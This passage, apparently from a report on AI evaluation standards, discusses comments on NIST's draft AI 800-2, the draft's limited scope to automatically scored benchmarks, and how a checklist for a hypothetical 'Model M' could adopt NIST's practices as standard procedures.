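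The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asks NIST to address evaluations used for certification and to recognize that people without technical training also rely on the results, including for regulatory compliance and insurance.

The draft's scope is narrower too. It would cover Model M's 200 questions if software marked the answers, but not a laboratory trial with novices. NIST accepts that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation aim, and expects to produce guidelines for other kinds of test. A best-practice document from the AAIMES Network, NAAIMES (2026), already refers evaluators to the draft for more detail on testing AI agents.

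A checklist could use NIST's practices as its standard procedures, so developers and auditors would not have to negotiate a method for each item. Model M's developer would still have to supply the value, the record and the tolerance.
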